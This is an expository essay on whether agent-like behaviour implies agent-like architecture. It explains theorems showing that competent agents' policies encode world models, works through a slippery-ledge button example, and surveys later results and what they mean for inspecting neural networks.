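Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean something like a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He thought the question was badly specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could find definitions that were useful, matched what he had in mind, and made the answer yes. But he thought trying would help clarify both agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture.

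An enormous lookup table could behave like an agent without searching, so agent-like behaviour doesn't seem to prove that there is an inner search. Garrabrant replied that the only way to get such a table might be to use an agent-like architecture to find it. A short program could print every possible table, but someone would still have to pick out the good one. His fuller claim therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to the observer's attention.

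Garrabrant had another reason for including the history. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for telling from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. For similar reasons, a kind of behaviour seems unlikely to match a kind of code perfectly. Garrabrant hoped that a claim about probabilities and whole causal histories would be more likely to hold.

The claim is almost guaranteed to be true if a "world model" can be anything that carries information about the world and "search" can be any process that yields information about outcomes. A commenter gave the example of the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. One could say that the wasp belongs to a larger agent, evolution, which searched using generations of ancestral wasps as its world model. Garrabrant wanted to include evolution, but suspected that it couldn't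 produce behaviour much more sophisticated than the wasp's without building an optimiser inside the animal. That suspicion is more interesting than the general claim because it concerns what happens at run time.

Alex Altair and colleagues, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), tried to turn the question into mathematics. Their agent has three parts: a world model that improves with experience, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects among those outcomes. They imagine running every policy in some large class in every environment in another class, for $t$ steps, and keeping only those that do well and have a short description:

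$$\{\pi : \text{performance}(\pi, t) \ge r \ \text{ and } \ \text{length}(\pi) \le \ell\}$$

The limit on length rules out lookup tables, because they need a row for every sequence of observations. A policy that produces the same behaviour in compressed form can still fit within the limit, and its structure is whatever makes the compression possible.

The environments also have to vary. If they were all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" would always reach the end, though it is barely agent-like. Altair and colleagues hope to show that the surviving policies must become more agent-like as runs get longer, required performance rises, and the permitted policy length falls. The limits can't be too strict, because no ten-line program will do well at everything. They therefore never set $\ell$ below the length of a policy that is an agent, and they measure performance by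 its distance from the ideal.

Ideally, someone could then use a network's size, running time and performance to calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have. Altair and colleagues stress that this is not yet even a conjecture, because they haven't defined "amount of agent structure" or most of the other terms. They would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

A limit on length is good at excluding lookup tables but may not exclude formulas. The cart's rule, for example, is shorter than any planner. Even in a class where each cart has a different motor, a controller that measures its motor and solves for its own rule could meet the limit. That controller has a world model, but it doesn't propose several actions and compare them. It therefore looks easier to prove that competent policies have world models than that they have planning modules, and there has been real progress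 on world models.

### How a policy gives away the odds

Richens and colleagues proved the central result, that an examiner can recover an environment's transition probabilities from a competent agent's policy. The environment must be finite, fully observed and unchanging, with at least two actions and every state reachable from every other. The chance of each next state must depend only on the present state and action.

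The simplest goal is to be in one of certain states, or take one of certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can follow one another in a fixed order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps *or* find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy the regret condition

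$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent may lose. The agent's choices must also be deterministic.

Suppose a step to the right on the slippery ledge reaches the fruit 70 per cent of the time, and after a fall the agent can climb a ladder and try again. An examiner who doesn't know the 70 per cent figure adds two buttons that do nothing. The agent achieves its goal if it presses the blue button and then succeeds *at most* $k$ times in ten attempts, or presses the red button and then succeeds *more than* $k$ times. The examiner sets this goal for each value of $k$ and records only which button the agent presses.

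| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | A perfect agent presses | An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue | Blue |

The perfect agent switches to blue at 7, so the examiner estimates the chance of success as 7/10. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may press the button with the worse chance as long as that chance is at least half the better one. It can switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

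In general, let $p$ be the true probability, $N$ the number of attempts, $X$ the number of successes and $k^*$ the value at which the agent switches. The agent pressed blue at $k^*$ and red just before it, so by the regret condition

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

Neither chance is very small, so $k^*$ can't be far out in either tail of the distribution of $X$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability the tails can hold, then gives

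$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with $N$ attempts has depth $n = 2N+1$, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the button takes one. Substituting this gives the error bound in terms of $n$:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The examiner repeats the procedure for every state, action and next state to recover the whole world model.

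Longer goals can make up for poor performance. The guaranteed accuracy is the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 as for a perfect agent on goals of depth 51. Rare events are an exception in practice, because a small absolute error can still be many times larger than the event's probability, so an imperfect agent may contain almost no information about an unlikely disaster.

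The theorem doesn't cover agents that are good only at goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose left and right both reach the fruit with probability $p$. Either choice is then optimal whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so we can't infer $p$ from the agent's choice.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's regret condition, so the method seems to work more widely than the theorem guarantees. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model. The experiment is good evidence that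 the procedure can extract an existing model, but it didn't include the model-free agents that make the theorem surprising.

### Good regulators and models that do nothing much

The idea is much older than this theorem. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof establishes less than the title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed response a model, but it could be the same action in every state.

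Later work either places stronger requirements on the regulator or makes a weaker claim about the model. Alfred Harwood published a generalisation of the theorem in January 2025, which LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists among the work on Garrabrant's question. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves that every good regulator *has* a model in a certain sense, but the model can be trivial.

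*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes a more demanding result from control theory, the *internal model principle*. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates it. For example, suppose a steady wind pushes the cart one metre per second. With the rule $u = -0.618x$, the cart comes to rest about 1.6 metres from the mark, where the controller's push balances the wind. An engineer can bring it all the way back by adding a memory that accumulates past errors. Once the cart is on the mark, the stored number stays constant and matches the wind. The controller now contains a small model of the wind, but it still computes only the move it makes.

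### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to choose at random. The agent must then achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because one that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always achieves at least half, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough for deterministic agents, so the competence required is far less general.

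Cifuentes shows that the recovery procedure still works when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is because the test goals have no time limit and refer to the true states. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose which button to press. After that, it can wander at random until it has happened to make enough attempts, and it may achieve its goal without realising it. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that a good agent needn't know the probabilities if the goals referred only to what it observes.

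*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that the agent is competent on average over the test goals, rather than at every goal. The argument treats each button press as a bet. At $k = 5$ in the table, an agent that presses blue a tenth of the time loses about 8 per cent of the best achievable chance. An agent that loses little on average must therefore bet correctly in most of the clear cases, and those bets are enough to recover the probabilities approximately.

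Nayebi also shows that the procedure can't recover whether a different move would have worked on a particular occasion. Suppose that left and right each reach the fruit half the time. In one world, a hidden patch of ice makes both moves succeed or both fail. In another, exactly one of them would succeed on any given occasion. Each move has the same chance of success in both worlds, so the recovered model is the same too. The examiner can't use it to work out whether left would have worked on an occasion when right failed. An agent can therefore be perfect at all these goals without having the information to answer that question.

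*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. For example, two mazes might have identical forks, with food on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the fork with different memories in each. If it always reaches the fork, loses ten points for a wrong turn, and has an average loss of at most one point in each maze, with no discount for delay, then the distributions of its memories in the two mazes must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

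This result is stronger than one about the policy alone because it concerns the agent's internals, but it still requires only that the agent remember which maze it is in. Yamin and colleagues also show that an observer could decode the local effects of actions from the agent's memory if that memory can already be used to predict the value of each action for a range of one-step test goals. Their first theorem doesn't establish that competent agents meet this condition.

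### Passing the examiner's test with one number

A program can pass the test on the ledge with a very short rule: press blue if $k$ is at least 7, otherwise press red, then keep stepping right. The examiner will correctly estimate the chance of reaching the fruit as 0.7. But the program only compares $k$ with a stored number. It never calculates the chance of getting at most $k$ successes or more than $k$, or works out what pressing the other button would lead to. The choice of the stored number depended on information about consequences, as did the choice of the cart's 0.618.

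This program handles only one small family of goals, while the full regret condition covers every goal up to some depth. The number of such goals grows too fast for any list of answers to cover them, so a real agent would have to compute its answers. But it could do this without comparing its possible actions. For example, it could store $p$ for every transition and press blue whenever $k$ is at least $Np$, which almost always gives the better button. Such an agent uses an explicit world model at run time, but on these goals it still doesn't evaluate the unchosen button. For more complicated goals, comparing the options may be the only practical method, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

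An inner search also doesn't guarantee success. A route planner with a bad map compares many roads and still fails to reach most destinations. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know a great deal about its environment but violate the regret condition because it plans badly. They say explicitly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. So the theorem supports Yudkowsky's view that good choices depend on information about consequences, but not his claim that an algorithm must extrapolate the consequences of several outputs.

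### What will it do next time?

The difference between encoding a model and comparing options matters most when something changes. Suppose the ice on the ledge melts, and a step to the right now succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The program with the number 7 will keep pressing blue at 7 and 8, even though red is now better there. An agent that stores $p$ and updates it will change its answer for every goal that involves that step. The examiner would have recovered the same figure from both before the ice melted.

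*Behavior versus structure* argues for looking inside AI systems because testers see only a small sample of the possible inputs. Two systems that agree on the sample may behave differently elsewhere, and their internal structure determines how. By contrast, someone who needs only the output can ignore the difference between quicksort and bubble sort, because both turn any list into the same sorted list. The essay also claims that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, which is too strong, since a planner will behave sensibly in a new place only if its map is right about that place.

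Even very general competence at goals doesn't guarantee that an agent can cope with a changed environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well to many such changes, like a doctor who adjusts treatments after someone has cured one of the diseases in a population, must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent that only pursues new goals in the same environment doesn't need all of that model. If a disease and a symptom always appear together, the agent can plan using how the pair changes from day to day, without knowing which causes the other. Its ignorance will show only when someone removes the symptom directly. Testing how a system handles changed conditions therefore requires changing them, as in Kenton and colleagues' test with the mouse, and not just setting more goals.

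For people who inspect networks, the theorem is useful mainly as a reason to look for world models. A network's policy is a function of its activations, so if the policy of a sufficiently competent network encodes a world model, its activations must too. Richens and colleagues hope researchers will be able to extract such models from capable systems and use them to check whether plans are safe. Their procedure can also recover an agent's beliefs about its environment, even false ones, if the agent pursues its goals competently given those beliefs.

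But the theorem doesn't show where in the network the information is, or whether it has a form that anyone would recognise. It might be in one component that predicts the next state, or in thousands of thresholds like the number 7. Editing the network can help distinguish these cases. If researchers change what it stores about one step on the ledge and its answers to many different goals change consistently, the network probably has a model that it uses. To test whether it also compares options, they have to find activity that represents an action it rejects, as researchers did in the chess and Sokoban networks, and check whether altering that activity changes the choice.
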